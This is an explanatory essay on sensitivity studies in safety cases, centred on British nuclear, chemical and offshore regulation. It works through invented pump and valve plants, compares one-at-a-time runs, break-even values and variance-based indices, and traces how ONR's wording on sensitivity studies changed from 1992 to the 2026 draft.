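# Sensitivity Analysis as a Disclosed Requirement in Safety Cases, from Engineered Systems to Advanced AI

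## Safety cases and their uncertain inputs

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. British law requires operators of nuclear plants, large chemical works and offshore oil platforms to write them, and developers of advanced AI have begun to write similar documents. The argument nearly always uses numbers and assumptions that nobody knows exactly, such as how often a pump fails or which way the wind will blow during an accident. In a sensitivity study, analysts change one or more of these inputs and rerun the analysis to see how far the result moves and whether the conclusion still holds. Some regulators require operators to do these studies and show them to someone outside the company.

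### Who writes the case and who checks it

The operator writes and owns the safety case. In the consultation draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses and inspects Britain's nuclear sites, assigns ownership to the people in the operator's organisation who are directly responsible for safety. Peter Wilkinson, an Australian offshore-safety official, explained in *Safety Cases* (2002) that only the operator knows the installation well enough to run it safely, so the operator works out what could go wrong and the regulator challenges the analysis.

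ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for its inspectors, repeats the International Atomic Energy Agency's rule for nuclear sites: the operator carries out and documents the assessment, someone independent verifies it, and the operator submits it to the regulator when a licence or permission depends on it. *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996) explained that the regulator must accept an offshore safety case before operations start. According to Wilkinson, an operator who then departs from the accepted case commits an offence. He also warned that some well-run installations have poor safety cases and some poor installations have flattering ones.

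A safety case supports its claims with arguments and its arguments with evidence. ONR's example is the claim that reactor fuel keeps its radioactive products sealed in during normal operation and during faults the designers anticipate. An argument for that claim might be that the fuel never gets hot enough to break its metal cladding. The evidence would include the temperature calculation, a report showing that the computer code used for it matches experiments, and the operating record of similar fuel. Assumptions enter in the argument, and ONR wants the operator to state them there.

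Conlin, Brabazon and Lee (2003) complained in *Exploring the Role and Content of the Safety Case* that most British safety reports described the plant and its management system without showing why either was good enough. They borrowed a model from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in which a sound argument needs a claim, facts, a reason why the facts bear on the claim, and general backing for that reason. A strong argument also needs a statement of how much confidence the claim deserves and of the circumstances in which it would be false. They thought many reports left out these last two elements because operators wanted to present a favourable picture. A sensitivity study can supply much of what was missing, since it shows at what value of an input the claim stops being true.

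### How the duty arose

Britain began requiring safety cases one industry at a time, mostly after disasters. Barrell (1992), then head of the offshore division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), observed that legislators often reconsider the rules only after a major accident.

The nuclear industry is the exception. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 made a licence compulsory, and one of the standard licence conditions now requires an adequate safety case. Conlin and colleagues date the nuclear regime to 1971. The chemical industry's regime started with the 1974 accident at Flixborough, where escaped cyclohexane exploded and killed 28 people on the site. HSE set up a panel of experts, whose ideas helped shape a European directive, as did the 1976 accident at Seveso in Italy. Britain implemented the directive in 1984 with regulations requiring manufacturers to write a safety report on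 their dangerous substances, the accidents these could cause and the measures against them.

Offshore operators had no duty to submit safety cases when fires and explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 men in July 1988. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) quotes the first, which was that regulations should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation. The resulting regulations took effect on 31 May 1993. *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*, in Oil & Gas Journal, reports that operators delivered 214 of 215 cases on time and the other a day late.

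These regimes mostly set goals and leave the operator to choose the means. Wilkinson uses two old factory rules to show how this differs from prescribing specific measures. A 1965 regulation on power presses was prescriptive. It forbade anyone to use a press after resetting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device. The Factories Act 1961 required secure fencing for every dangerous part of machinery, but left the owner to work out which parts were dangerous and how to fence them. Safety case law is broader still. It requires the operator to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means spending on safety in proportion to the risk. American offshore regulation stayed prescriptive, and Paterson, in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*, records calls after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster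 to move it towards the British model.

An inspector enforcing the power press regulation checks whether the test took place, but under a goal-setting regime the inspector has to judge an analysis whose methods and inputs were chosen by the operator, who has an interest in the result. The inspector cannot properly check that result without knowing how much it depends on the operator's choices.

In Britain, however, any demand for more analysis now meets resistance. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) calls nuclear safety cases excessively detailed and asks for concise, practical statements instead. In June 2026, ONR responded by replacing two older guides with a single one, which *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) presents as a way to remove unnecessary detail. Any requirement for sensitivity studies therefore has to justify the length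 it adds to a safety case.

### What counts as safe enough

To conclude that a plant is safe enough, the operator needs an acceptance criterion, a limit that the result must meet. ONR's 2026 draft includes one for the risk that an individual, on or off the site, dies from radiation released in accidents. Under the draft, a risk above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and inspectors should not press for improvements if the risk is below 1 in 1,000,000 a year.

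The figures are provisional. The consultation closed on 18 September 2026, and ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gives December 2026 as the date for the final text. ONR also intends to update the risk framework after a government panel reports on what level of nuclear risk is tolerable. The boundary is not a legal limit. The figures guide inspectors, and operators may use their own measures. The legal duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable still applies below the boundary.

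An invented plant shows how a result gets compared with such a limit. Suppose that a fault occurs once a year and that either of two pumps can deal with it. Each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts. If both fail, the plant releases radioactive material, and the person most at risk has a 1 in 5 chance of dying. If the pumps fail independently of each other, the yearly risk to that person is

1 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/5 = 1/50,000.

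That is five times better than the boundary. It is the operator's base case, the analysis run with the operator's preferred inputs. Real analyses have many more inputs. For someone outside the fence, ONR lists the chance of receiving a given dose, the wind and weather, the effect of protective actions such as evacuation, and where the analyst assumes the person is.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

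Analysts commonly sort the uncertainty in such a calculation into parameters, models and completeness.

A parameter is a number in the calculation, here the 1 in 100 chance that each pump fails to start. Suppose this figure comes from 300 test starts with three failures. Three failures are too few to estimate the rate precisely. A standard 90 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 370 to about 1 in 39, so the operator could have entered a much lower or much higher rate without contradicting the tests.

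Model uncertainty concerns the form of the calculation. Multiplying 1/100 by 1/100 is right only if nothing disables both pumps at once. If one pump failure in ten comes from a shared cause, such as a batch of bad fuel or a fire in the room that houses both pumps, they fail together about once in 925 attempts instead of once in 10,000. The risk rises to about 1 in 4,600 a year, more than twice the boundary, because the analyst replaced one reasonable-looking assumption with another while every measured number stayed the same.

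Completeness concerns what the analysis leaves out. Wilkinson describes a 1970s oil platform whose owner had added a pipeline from another field. The operator noticed only while preparing the safety case that long stretches of pressure-relief pipework, where any failure would have had major consequences, had no emergency shutdown valves. The repair cost about £6 million. An analysis made before that discovery would have had no input for such a failure, so a sensitivity analysis could not have covered it.

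### Best estimates and deliberate pessimism

For a doubtful input, an operator can use a best estimate, which is the value it thinks most realistic, or a conservative assumption, which is deliberately worse than expected so that it leaves a margin. Entering 1 in 50 for each pump instead of 1 in 100 is conservative, and it gives a risk of 1 in 12,500 a year, which is still inside the boundary.

ONR wants best estimates for comparison with its risk figures, because those figures come from actual industrial experience and a pessimistic result would not be comparable. Where a best estimate is impracticable, ONR accepts reasonably conservative assumptions. Elsewhere in the same draft, ONR expects operators to offset uncertainty with conservatism, for example in material properties or methods of analysis, and to check that several layers of conservatism are not disproportionate when combined. The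 guide that ONR replaced in June, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), said more bluntly that pessimism can mislead the people who use the case to make decisions and can hide where more work is needed.

Conservative inputs may be enough in a simple plant, but they protect only against the errors the operator had in mind. The 1 in 50 figure allows for pumps that are less reliable than the tests suggested, but not for a fire that disables both. Readers also cannot tell how much margin remains, since "conservative" can describe an input one per cent worse than expected or one ten times worse.

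### What a reviewer can see

A sensitivity study shows the margin. If the pumps in the example are made less reliable, the risk rises, reaching 1 in 10,000 when each pump fails about once in 45 attempts. That failure rate is the break-even value, the value of an input at which the result just reaches the acceptance criterion. For shared causes the break-even value is about 4 per cent, so the plant exceeds the criterion if more than one pump failure in 25 disables both pumps.

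In an uncertainty analysis, the analyst gives every uncertain input a range of values with probabilities attached, runs the calculation for thousands of combinations and reports the spread of results. For the two pumps, it might show that nineteen in twenty combinations stay within the boundary. If the ranges are right, the reader can judge how confident to be overall, but cannot tell from the spread alone which input to worry about. A sensitivity study identifies that input but does not show how likely the bad value is. An operator can do one without the other, so a regulator who asks for "treatment of uncertainty" may get either.

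A second plant has the same layout as the first and the same figure of 1 in 100 for each pump, but its figure comes from 30 failures in 3,000 test starts. The comparison leaves aside shared causes of failure at both plants.

| | First plant | Second plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pump failures in tests | 3 in 300 | 30 in 3,000 |
| Pump failure rate in the base case | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Yearly risk in the base case | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
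| Upper end of the 90 per cent interval for the failure rate | about 1 in 39 | about 1 in 74 |
| Yearly risk at that rate | about 1 in 7,600 | about 1 in 27,000 |

A reviewer who sees only the base case cannot tell the plants apart, because both show 1 in 50,000 and the same fivefold margin. Yet at the pessimistic end of its own test data, the first plant fails the criterion, while the second passes comfortably. A margin means little unless the reviewer knows how far the inputs could reasonably move and how strongly the result responds. Here the failure rate enters the calculation twice, so pumps that fail a little over twice as often as assumed use up the whole margin. A careful reviewer could ask for the test records and redo the calculation for two pumps in a minute. But the operator holds the model of a whole power station, and the reviewer often cannot run it, so the reviewer depends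 on the reruns that the operator chooses or is obliged to show.

### Showing it to whom

Disclosure means showing the sensitivity studies to someone outside the team that made the safety case, and how useful a study is depends on who sees it.

A regulator can withhold permission, send the case back and ask for another rerun, and it can usually look at designs that the operator would never publish. An independent reviewer has expertise and a fresh eye but no such powers. The reviewer need not be an outsider, because ONR treats independent review and challenge as part of the operator's own process for producing the case. The reviewer's findings may never leave the company unless a rule requires them to be passed to the regulator.

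The public generally sees the least. After Flixborough, British experts proposed a strategy that included warning people near a hazardous site about the dangers and what to do in an emergency. Such warnings are useful to neighbours but don't show how uncertain the risk figure is. *Nuclear regulators publish new frameworks to streamline reactor design assessment* explains that ONR publishes executive summaries of some reports so that the public can follow its work. Such a summary can include the finding that a plant meets the criterion but omit every rerun of the analysis in which it did not.

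## What a sensitivity study can and cannot show

An operator can rerun a safety analysis in many ways, and a reviewer who sees only some of the reruns may be misled even if every number is correct. The methods are easiest to compare on one small plant. The plant used here is invented, like the two-pump plant, but its base case already allows for shared causes of failure.

Two relief valves protect a vessel from excess pressure, and either valve is enough. Pressure rises dangerously once every ten years on average (0.1 demands a year). Each valve fails to open with probability p = 0.01. A share b = 0.02 of those failures has a cause that disables both valves at once, such as a blocked common pipe. If neither valve opens, the vessel bursts.

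Both valves can fail for separate reasons, which has probability ((1 − b)p)², or a shared cause can disable the pair, which has probability bp. The accident frequency is therefore

0.1 × [((1 − b)p)² + bp].

In the base case this gives about 3.0 accidents per 100,000 years (3.0 × 10⁻⁵ a year), the unit used for all the results that follow. Shared causes account for two-thirds of that rate but only one in fifty valve failures. The acceptance criterion is 10 accidents per 100,000 years (10⁻⁴ a year).

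### Changing one input at a time

In the simplest kind of study, the analyst changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their base-case values. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* describes this as the most popular practice in the literature. For the two valves, this method gives the second and third rows of this table.

| | p | b | Accidents per 100,000 years | Within the limit of 10? |
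| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base case | 0.01 | 0.02 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Less reliable valves | 0.02 | 0.02 | 7.8 | Yes |
| More shared failures | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5.9 | Yes |
| Both changes | 0.02 | 0.05 | 13.6 | No |

An operator who disclosed only the first three rows could truthfully write that the plant meets its criterion under every change tested. The fourth row fails for two reasons. Adding the separate increases, 4.9 and 2.9, to the base case already gives 10.8. The other 2.8 comes from an interaction, because raising the fraction of failures that are shared does more harm when there are more failures.

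The gap widens as the number of inputs grows. Suppose the analyst rescales every input to run from −1 to 1. With two inputs, the possible combinations fill a square. The one-at-a-time runs all lie on a cross through its centre, inside the circle that touches the four sides. That circle covers 79 per cent of the square and misses the corners, where both inputs are far from their base values. With three inputs, the matching sphere fills 52 per cent of a cube, and with ten, its equivalent fills 0.25 per cent of the space. Andrea Saltelli, a long-standing critic of one-at-a-time analysis, uses this geometry when he writes that the method leaves 99.75 per cent of the possible combinations unexplored in a ten-input model.

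For some safety models, the percentage makes the problem look worse than it is. In the valve plant, we know which direction is bad for each input, so one extra run with both inputs at their worst values gives the worst result anywhere in the square. The unexplored space is more worrying when an input can act in either direction. For example, a stronger wind dilutes a cloud of toxic gas but also carries it further, so nobody can tell in advance which combination of wind, leak size and distance is worst.

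One-at-a-time runs do have a real advantage. They are cheap, and when the result moves, the reader knows why.

### Finding the break-even value

The result of a one-at-a-time run depends on how far the analyst moves the input. An analyst can avoid that choice by solving for the break-even value. The valve plant reaches 10 accidents per 100,000 years when b is about 0.092 with p held at 0.01, or when p is about 0.0235 with b held at 0.02.

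A reviewer can use these break-even values without trusting the operator's idea of a reasonable range. An engineer who has seen similar valves share a tenth of their failures knows that the plant has a problem. But each value holds only if the other inputs stay fixed, as the next table shows.

| Valve failure probability p | Break-even share of shared failures b |
| --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.092 |
| 0.015 | 0.053 |
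| 0.02 | 0.031 |
| 0.0235 | 0.020 |

A break-even share of 0.092 looks comfortable because it is more than four times the base-case value. If the valves are half as reliable as the operator thought, the break-even share falls to 0.031 and most of that margin disappears. An operator who reports only the first row has disclosed much less than one who reports all four. With three or more uncertain inputs, a full table becomes unwieldy, and someone has to decide which pairs of inputs to tabulate.

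### Changing inputs together

The thorough approach is to run every combination of input values. If each input has a normal value and a bad one, two inputs require 4 runs, ten require 1,024 and twenty require more than a million. At an hour a run, twenty inputs would take one computer over a century.

Analysts can also use methods that need fewer runs. They can change inputs in pairs, which takes 45 runs for ten inputs and would have caught the failure in the valve plant. They can also set every input to its bad value in a single run. If the plant passes, and the analysts know which end of each range is bad, no combination within the ranges can fail. A plant that fails this run may still be safe, because the inputs are unlikely to all be that bad at once. If ten independent inputs each have a 1 in 20 chance of being that bad, the chance that all ten are is about 1 in 10 trillion.

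Random sampling, the method of an uncertainty analysis, lies between these extremes. If p is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.02, and b is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.05, the valve plant exceeds its limit in one case out of four. This result is only as reliable as the assumption that the values are equally likely.

### Swapping the model

All of these reruns use the same formula, which assumes that a valve is equally reliable at every demand. Suppose that one demand in ten comes in freezing weather, when each valve fails with probability 0.091, and that each fails with probability 0.001 the rest of the time. The average is still 0.01 and b is still 0.02, but the accident frequency rises from 3.0 to 9.96, just below the limit, because the failures now cluster on cold days. An analyst could not have discovered the effect of the weather by changing p or b, only by questioning the formula's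 assumption that reliability is constant.

Some modelling choices have no counterpart in the physical system, so measuring that system cannot show how much they affect the result. Dunning, McGahey and colleagues (2007), in *Exploring the sensitivity of RASP HLM+ to variations in input*, tested the model behind England's national flood-risk assessment at sites on a river, an estuary and the coast. They varied physical inputs, such as water levels and the height of flood defences, and also the number of flood events the model uses to draw its curve of water level against rarity. The calculated risk was very sensitive to that number, and they recommended using at least 40 events.

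Operators can rerun an analysis only with models that somebody has built. Separate teams given the same plant tend to build different models, so an operator's own reruns usually cover only part of the range of defensible models.

### Variance-based indices

For a model with dozens of inputs, analysts may prefer a single number that says how much each input matters. The usual choice is a variance-based index, or Sobol' index, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. The analyst gives every input Xᵢ a range with probabilities attached, which makes the result Y uncertain too. The variance of Y, written Var(Y), measures its spread. The first-order index of an input is

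Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average result when Xᵢ has a given value and the other inputs vary. The index is the variance of that average as Xᵢ changes, as a share of the total variance of Y. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (Vannucci, 2026) equivalently describes the index as the share of the variance that one could expect to remove by fixing Xᵢ.

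The total index also counts the input's interactions with other inputs:

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y),

where X₋ᵢ stands for every input except Xᵢ. It is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if someone knew all the other inputs exactly. As *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) explains, the gap between the total index and the first-order index measures the interactions.

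We can calculate the first-order and total indices by hand from the four results in the first table, treating each value of p and of b as equally likely. The variance of the results is 15.1. The average result is 4.4 when p is 0.01 and 10.7 when p is 0.02. The variance of those two averages is 9.9, so the first-order index of p is 9.9/15.1, or 0.65. The same steps give 0.31 for b. The remaining 0.03 comes from the interaction between p and b and counts toward both total indices, which are 0.69 for p and 0.35 for b.

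*Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) recommends the first-order index for ranking inputs, which shows an operator where better data would help most. The total index is for deciding which inputs can be held constant. If an input's total index is close to zero, the analyst can fix it anywhere in its range with almost no effect on the output. A first-order index close to zero does not justify fixing an input, because the input may still affect the output in combination with others.

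According to Vannucci, the standard method takes N(k + 2) runs, where k is the number of inputs and N is the sample size. With 20 inputs and a sample of 1,000, that is 22,000 runs, which is too many for a slow model. The formulas also assume that the inputs are independent.

A more basic drawback for a safety case is that the indices do not depend on the acceptance criterion. If the valves faced one demand a year instead of one in ten years, every result in the table would be ten times higher and even the base case would fail, but the indices would still be 0.65 and 0.31. An operator could disclose a complete set of indices without indicating to the reviewer whether the plant is safe enough.

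### What the reruns cannot settle

The choice of ranges can reverse the conclusion. If the bad value of b is 0.10 instead of 0.05, its first-order index rises from 0.31 to 0.60, while the index of p falls to 0.33. The operator would now spend its money on shared causes rather than reliability, even though the valves have not changed.

Dunning and colleagues tried to base their ranges on how people measure each input. For the Thames, they had typical errors in water level, from 0.1 metres for a yearly flood to 0.3 metres for a 1-in-10,000-year flood, and they also ran the model with both figures doubled. They knew less about the River Stour, so they used the Thames figures there too. This was sensible, and because they explained it, readers can see where the ranges are weak.

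They also defined their sensitivity bands in advance. A change of less than 5 per cent in the probability of flooding counted as insensitive, an increase of 20 to 100 per cent as sensitive and one of 100 to 500 per cent as very sensitive. Fixing the bands in advance stops an analyst from choosing a flattering label afterwards, but a safety case also needs to show how close the result is to the limit. By these bands the valve plant is very sensitive to a doubling of p, yet it stays within the limit. A plant with a base case of 9.9 would exceed the limit after a 2 per cent increase, which the bands class as insensitive.

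Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Poor maintenance might make the valves less reliable and also give them more failures in common. In the extreme case, p = 0.02 always occurs with b = 0.05, and p = 0.01 with b = 0.02. The plant then exceeds its limit half the time instead of a quarter of the time. A one-at-a-time run changes one input without the other, so it describes a plant that cannot exist. The indices also become misleading. Knowing either input now settles the result, so both first-order indices equal 1 and both total indices equal 0. An analyst who followed the usual rule of fixing every input with a total index of zero would fix both and report no uncertainty.

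Real correlations are weaker, but they cause the same kind of distortion. According to *Local Polynomial Estimation for Sensitivity Analysis on Models With Correlated Inputs* (2008), first-order indices for correlated inputs count the same information several times and become hard to interpret. They still identify the input that would reduce the variance most if someone could fix its value.

None of these methods can reveal a missing accident scenario, like the one on Wilkinson's oil platform. Suppose the vessel can also crack at a weld, at normal pressure, about once in 5,000 years. That alone is 20 accidents per 100,000 years, twice the limit. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, expect such omissions for systems like self-driving cars, whose surroundings nobody can specify completely. They call the resulting gaps "ontological" uncertainty. These gaps include conditions the designers did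 not know about and some they could not have known about.

An analyst can at least calculate how often an overlooked scenario would have to happen to break the limit. The valve plant has room for 7.0 more accidents per 100,000 years, so the scenario would have to happen more often than about once in 14,000 years. The engineers can sensibly discuss whether they would have noticed a scenario that rare, but rerunning the analysis cannot answer that question.

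Finally, a small effect is reassuring only if the model could have shown a large one. An operator who assumed that the valves fail independently would use p² as the probability that both fail. Shared failures would then have no effect on the result, because b does not appear in the formula. Dunning and colleagues handled a milder case well. At the site they tested, the level of the ground at the foot of the flood defences made little difference to the calculated risk. They recommended repeating the test at a coastal site where someone had actually measured the ground level, rather than concluding that it was unimportant.

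### Lowering confidence in a piece of evidence

A safety case also contains claims with no frequency attached, for example that the software is correct or that a competent person reviewed the tests. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, apply sensitivity analysis to the argument itself. They draw it as a tree, with the main safety claim at the top and evidence at the bottom. Each piece of evidence gets a level of confidence x, and each link gets a strength v, which says how well the evidence would support the claim if it were sound. Where several pieces of evidence support a claim independently, confidence in the claim is

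1 − (1 − k) × (1 − x₁v₁) × (1 − x₂v₂) × …,

where k is the confidence that the claim would deserve with no evidence at all. A second formula covers claims that need all of their supports to hold.

Their small example is the claim that an algorithm is correct. The team has 90 per cent confidence in its test results, but the tests cover so few cases that the link from them to the claim gets only 17 per cent. A mathematical proof would establish the claim, so its link gets 100 per cent, but nobody has fully checked the proof and confidence in it is 50 per cent. With k at zero, the formula gives 58 per cent confidence in the claim. Removing all confidence in the tests lowers that figure to 50 per cent, while removing all confidence in the proof lowers it to 15 per cent. The team should therefore get the proof checked before it runs more tests.

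This is also one-at-a-time analysis, and Hobbs and colleagues noticed that it has the same weakness here as in the valve plant. After one safety case had been issued, engineers discovered that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every test that used it, in branches of the tree that were not shown as connected. Hobbs and colleagues' remedy is to label each piece of evidence with the people and equipment that produced it, then lower confidence in everything that shares a label.

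One test used a safety argument for a train control system, with 58 claims, 42 pieces of evidence and 5 nodes that explain the reasoning. A program searched the argument's labels for suspicious patterns and found that a reviewer, Jane Green, had approved a 29-page report less than three hours after receiving it. The program then treated all her other approvals as doubtful. Because she had approved nearly all the verification reports, she was in effect a shared cause of failure for the whole argument, and confidence in the top claim fell by 67.68 per cent.

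Hobbs and colleagues do not report how much the program lowered its confidence in each approval, and the size of the fall depends on that. They warn against spurious decimal places, and the two in 67.68 are hard to defend. Still, the finding that so much depends on one reviewer holds for any reasonable choice of numbers, and a regulator could act on it by asking who else had read the reports. They acknowledge that the example is artificial, and they found typing in the labels tedious. They add that a lazy reviewer could get around the program by leaving a report unread for a couple of days before approving it.

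### The dispute over numerical confidence

Whether numerical estimates of confidence in a safety argument mean anything is disputed. In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve techniques. They reproduced the published examples where they could, then altered them to see whether the answers stayed plausible. For nine of the twelve techniques, they found a case where the answer was implausible.

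In one test, Graydon and Holloway ran a sensitivity study on a published example, which had concluded with 89.5 per cent confidence that a system was safe, on the grounds that its engineers had eliminated two hazards. The example assumed 85 per cent confidence that the list of hazards was complete. Raising that input to 99.9 per cent gave 90 per cent confidence in safety, and cutting it to 0.1 per cent still gave 86 per cent. The sensible reading is that the technique is broken, because nobody who thought the list almost certainly incomplete would be 86 per cent sure that the system was safe. An operator could still have presented the result as good news, by pointing out that the conclusion hardly depends on whether the hazard list is complete.

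Another example had 21 hazards and a score, from 0 to 1, for how well the evidence supported the top claim. When Graydon and Holloway made the evidence on one hazard strongly unfavourable, the score fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, because the favourable evidence on the other twenty outweighed it. They then listed nineteen of those twenty as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score fell to 0.08. The results of a sensitivity study that uses this technique would depend heavily on how the operator had grouped its hazards.

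The technique behind the railway study comes from an earlier paper by Hobbs and Lloyd, which was among the twelve. Graydon and Holloway found no counterexample to it, but only because they could not work out precisely what the claims in its example meant. The only evidence they saw that it worked was its inventors' own experience.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that most of the problem comes from applying arithmetic to bad arguments. In their approach, reviewers first look for objections and check that the argument is logically sound, and they calculate confidence only if the argument passes. If almost nobody believed the hazard list was complete, the process would stop before any calculation. They also multiply confidence in the hazard list by confidence in the rest of the argument, so the original example gets 76.5 per cent instead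 of 89.5. If confidence in the list were 0.1 per cent, multiplication would give a believable result for the top claim, less than 0.1 per cent.

The reply deals well with the hazard list. It is less convincing about a single weak claim among many, because Bloomfield and Rushby accept that their own method is not particularly sensitive to such a claim either. They rely on the logical check to catch it. That works when the claim is plainly false, but an outside reviewer would still want to know how doubtful a claim has to be before the check rejects it. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example about the numbering of hazards contrived, and argue that if an operator splits one test campaign into ten, each part deserves less confidence than the whole, so the total should come out about right. That holds if the people who assign the confidence lower it for each part.

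Bloomfield and Rushby have given up two of their own methods for general use. One multiplied the confidence in all the supporting claims, and the other added up the doubts. Both drove confidence in the top claim very low, almost regardless of the argument's content. With 42 pieces of evidence at 99 per cent confidence each, the first method gives 66 per cent confidence in the top claim and the second gives 58. They still use the methods in special cases and to find weak spots.

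Graydon and Holloway had asked for evidence that different analysts get similar figures for the same argument, and that systems with low figures go on to have more accidents. A better formula cannot supply that evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that few practitioners in published surveys and interviews were enthusiastic about quantitative methods, but they hope simpler calculations will win people over. Without the evidence Graydon and Holloway wanted, the fall of 67.68 per cent justifies checking Jane Green's reviews, but not rejecting the train control system.

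## What regulators ask for in writing

Britain's nuclear regulators have asked for sensitivity studies in almost the same words since 1992. Those words specify what kinds of input an operator should vary, but not how far to vary them, whether to vary them together, or what happens if the plant fails a rerun of the analysis. The US nuclear regulator specifies more of these details. In Dutch chemical regulation, the government chooses the model and most of the data, so the operator has few choices left to test.

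### Four editions of the British principles

HSE regulated nuclear safety before ONR. Under its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Plants* (1992), inspectors expected the licensee to study how sensitive the fault analysis was to "the assumptions made, the data used and the methods of calculation". Fault analysis is the part of a nuclear safety case that works out what happens when equipment fails, people make mistakes or an outside event such as an earthquake affects the plant.

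HSE also wanted to know how sensitive the conclusions were. If the operator of the valve plant reports that doubling the valves' failure probability raises the accident frequency from 3.0 to 7.8 per 100,000 years, that shows only how sensitive the analysis is. The operator also has to say whether the conclusion still holds, which it does here because the plant stays within its limit of 10 per 100,000 years.

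The 1992 principles allowed an operator to use judgement where it had no relevant statistics for an input, but required it to state the basis for that judgement and pay particular attention to how much the estimated risk depended on it. HSE also expected the licensee to check the whole fault analysis independently, if possible with different methods or models.

Later editions kept the phrase about assumptions, data and methods and changed what surrounds it.

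| Edition | What the studies cover | What the operator should do if the result depends on modelling assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | Fault analysis | Support it with independent methods and computer codes, as far as practicable |
| 2006 | Fault analysis | Support it with independent methods and computer codes |
| 2014 | Any analysis that supports the safety case | Support it with independent methods and, where relevant, computer codes |
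| 2026 draft | Any analysis that supports the safety case | No specific instruction |

HSE removed the words "by the licensee" and "as far as practicable" in the 2006 edition, which ONR has since marked as superseded. Neither deletion changed much, because the operator still wrote the safety case and inspectors still used judgement in applying the whole document.

A new sentence on conservative assumptions, added in 2006, mattered more. A probabilistic safety assessment combines failure frequencies and consequences into an estimate of risk. In 1992, an operator that could not use best estimates in this assessment could use reasonably conservative assumptions instead. From 2006, it also had to establish how sensitive the risk was to those assumptions. This matters because "conservative" can describe an input one per cent worse than expected or one ten times worse. HSE also began asking for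 the sensitivity to assumptions about how the plant and its operators behave. But it replaced the instruction to test unsupported judgements with a request to give "careful consideration" to their effect, which an operator can claim to have done without running any analysis.

ONR's 2014 edition followed a review prompted by the Fukushima accident. It extended sensitivity studies beyond fault analysis, for example to the calculations that show a structure is strong enough. ONR also expected safety cases to identify areas of optimism and uncertainty "together with their significance", so the operator has to say which uncertainties matter as well as list them.

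The 2014 edition also told inspectors that when a result is close to a numerical target, they should assess the uncertainties, for instance through sensitivity analyses, and treat the targets as approximate. HSE had already warned them in 2006 not to get drawn into arguments about refining the data to gain a small reduction. ONR added that where a plant only just meets a target, inspectors should take a pessimistic view of the estimated risk. An operator that lowers its estimate from 10.1 to 9.9 accidents per 100,000 years, against a limit of 10, should therefore gain nothing by doing so.

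### What the 2026 draft removes and adds

ONR's 2026 draft keeps the main sentence on sensitivity studies. Below that sentence, it replaces the instruction about independent methods with a general statement that operators should use sensitivity analysis "to manage uncertainties".

In the valve plant, allowing for cold days raised the result from 3.0 to 9.96 accidents per 100,000 years. Under the 2014 wording, an operator who found such a difference would have to support the result with an independent method. The draft drops this requirement, though it still expects operators to validate their models against experience, experiments or tests, and to consider comparing them with other models where that is impossible. Validation is a general check on the model, whereas the dropped requirement applied when a study had shown that the answer depended on the model.

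Two other deletions weaken the demand. The principle on uncertainty no longer mentions significance, so an operator could address an uncertainty with a conservative margin without showing how much of the margin the uncertainty uses up. The new risk framework also omits the advice to test uncertainties with sensitivity analyses and to be pessimistic when a result passes only narrowly.

The 2014 edition called for probabilistic safety assessments to show how sensitive their results were to assumptions about the plant and its operators. The draft extends this to "any assumptions made", and it also calls for operators to describe and justify simplifications, omissions and optimism in the model.

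The draft also has a more specific test for design basis faults, the faults that the plant's safety equipment must be able to handle. The operator should demonstrate that a small change in a parameter does not disproportionately increase the radiological consequences, a jump that engineers call a cliff edge. ONR says the parameters should include the severity and frequency of the event that starts the fault. Earlier editions had a similar test for accidents just beyond the design basis.

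Even here, the operator has to decide what "small" means. Suppose a flood expected once in 10,000 years reaches 5.0 metres at a site whose emergency pumps stand at 5.2 metres. If the operator tests a rise of 0.1 metres, the pumps stay dry, but a rise of 0.3 metres floods them. Dunning and colleagues used 0.3 metres as the typical error for a flood that rare on the Thames, so the larger rise is a fair test. An operator that reported only the smaller rise could still say it had looked for a cliff edge and found none.

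In its consultation document, ONR (2026) says it shortened the text to remove unnecessary narrative, separate its main expectations from detailed guidance, and express them without prescribing methods. These aims are reasonable, and ONR could restore the instruction on independent methods in the technical guides that accompany the principles. However, none of the 31 numbered items in the consultation form mentions sensitivity studies, so respondents would have had to notice the deletion themselves.

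The draft is not final. ONR (2025) planned to publish the new edition in the summer of 2026, but the date has since moved to December. Until then, inspectors have the 2014 edition, last revised in January 2020. ONR has said it is open to a further revision after the new edition.

### What force the principles have

The British principles are instructions to inspectors, and ONR says they are neither intended nor sufficient as design or operational standards. Most principles in the 2026 draft, including the one on sensitivity studies, use "should"; "must" appears in the fundamental principles, which closely follow legal and international obligations. The inspector chooses which principles are relevant to a plant, and an operator may take a different approach if it achieves equivalent safety.

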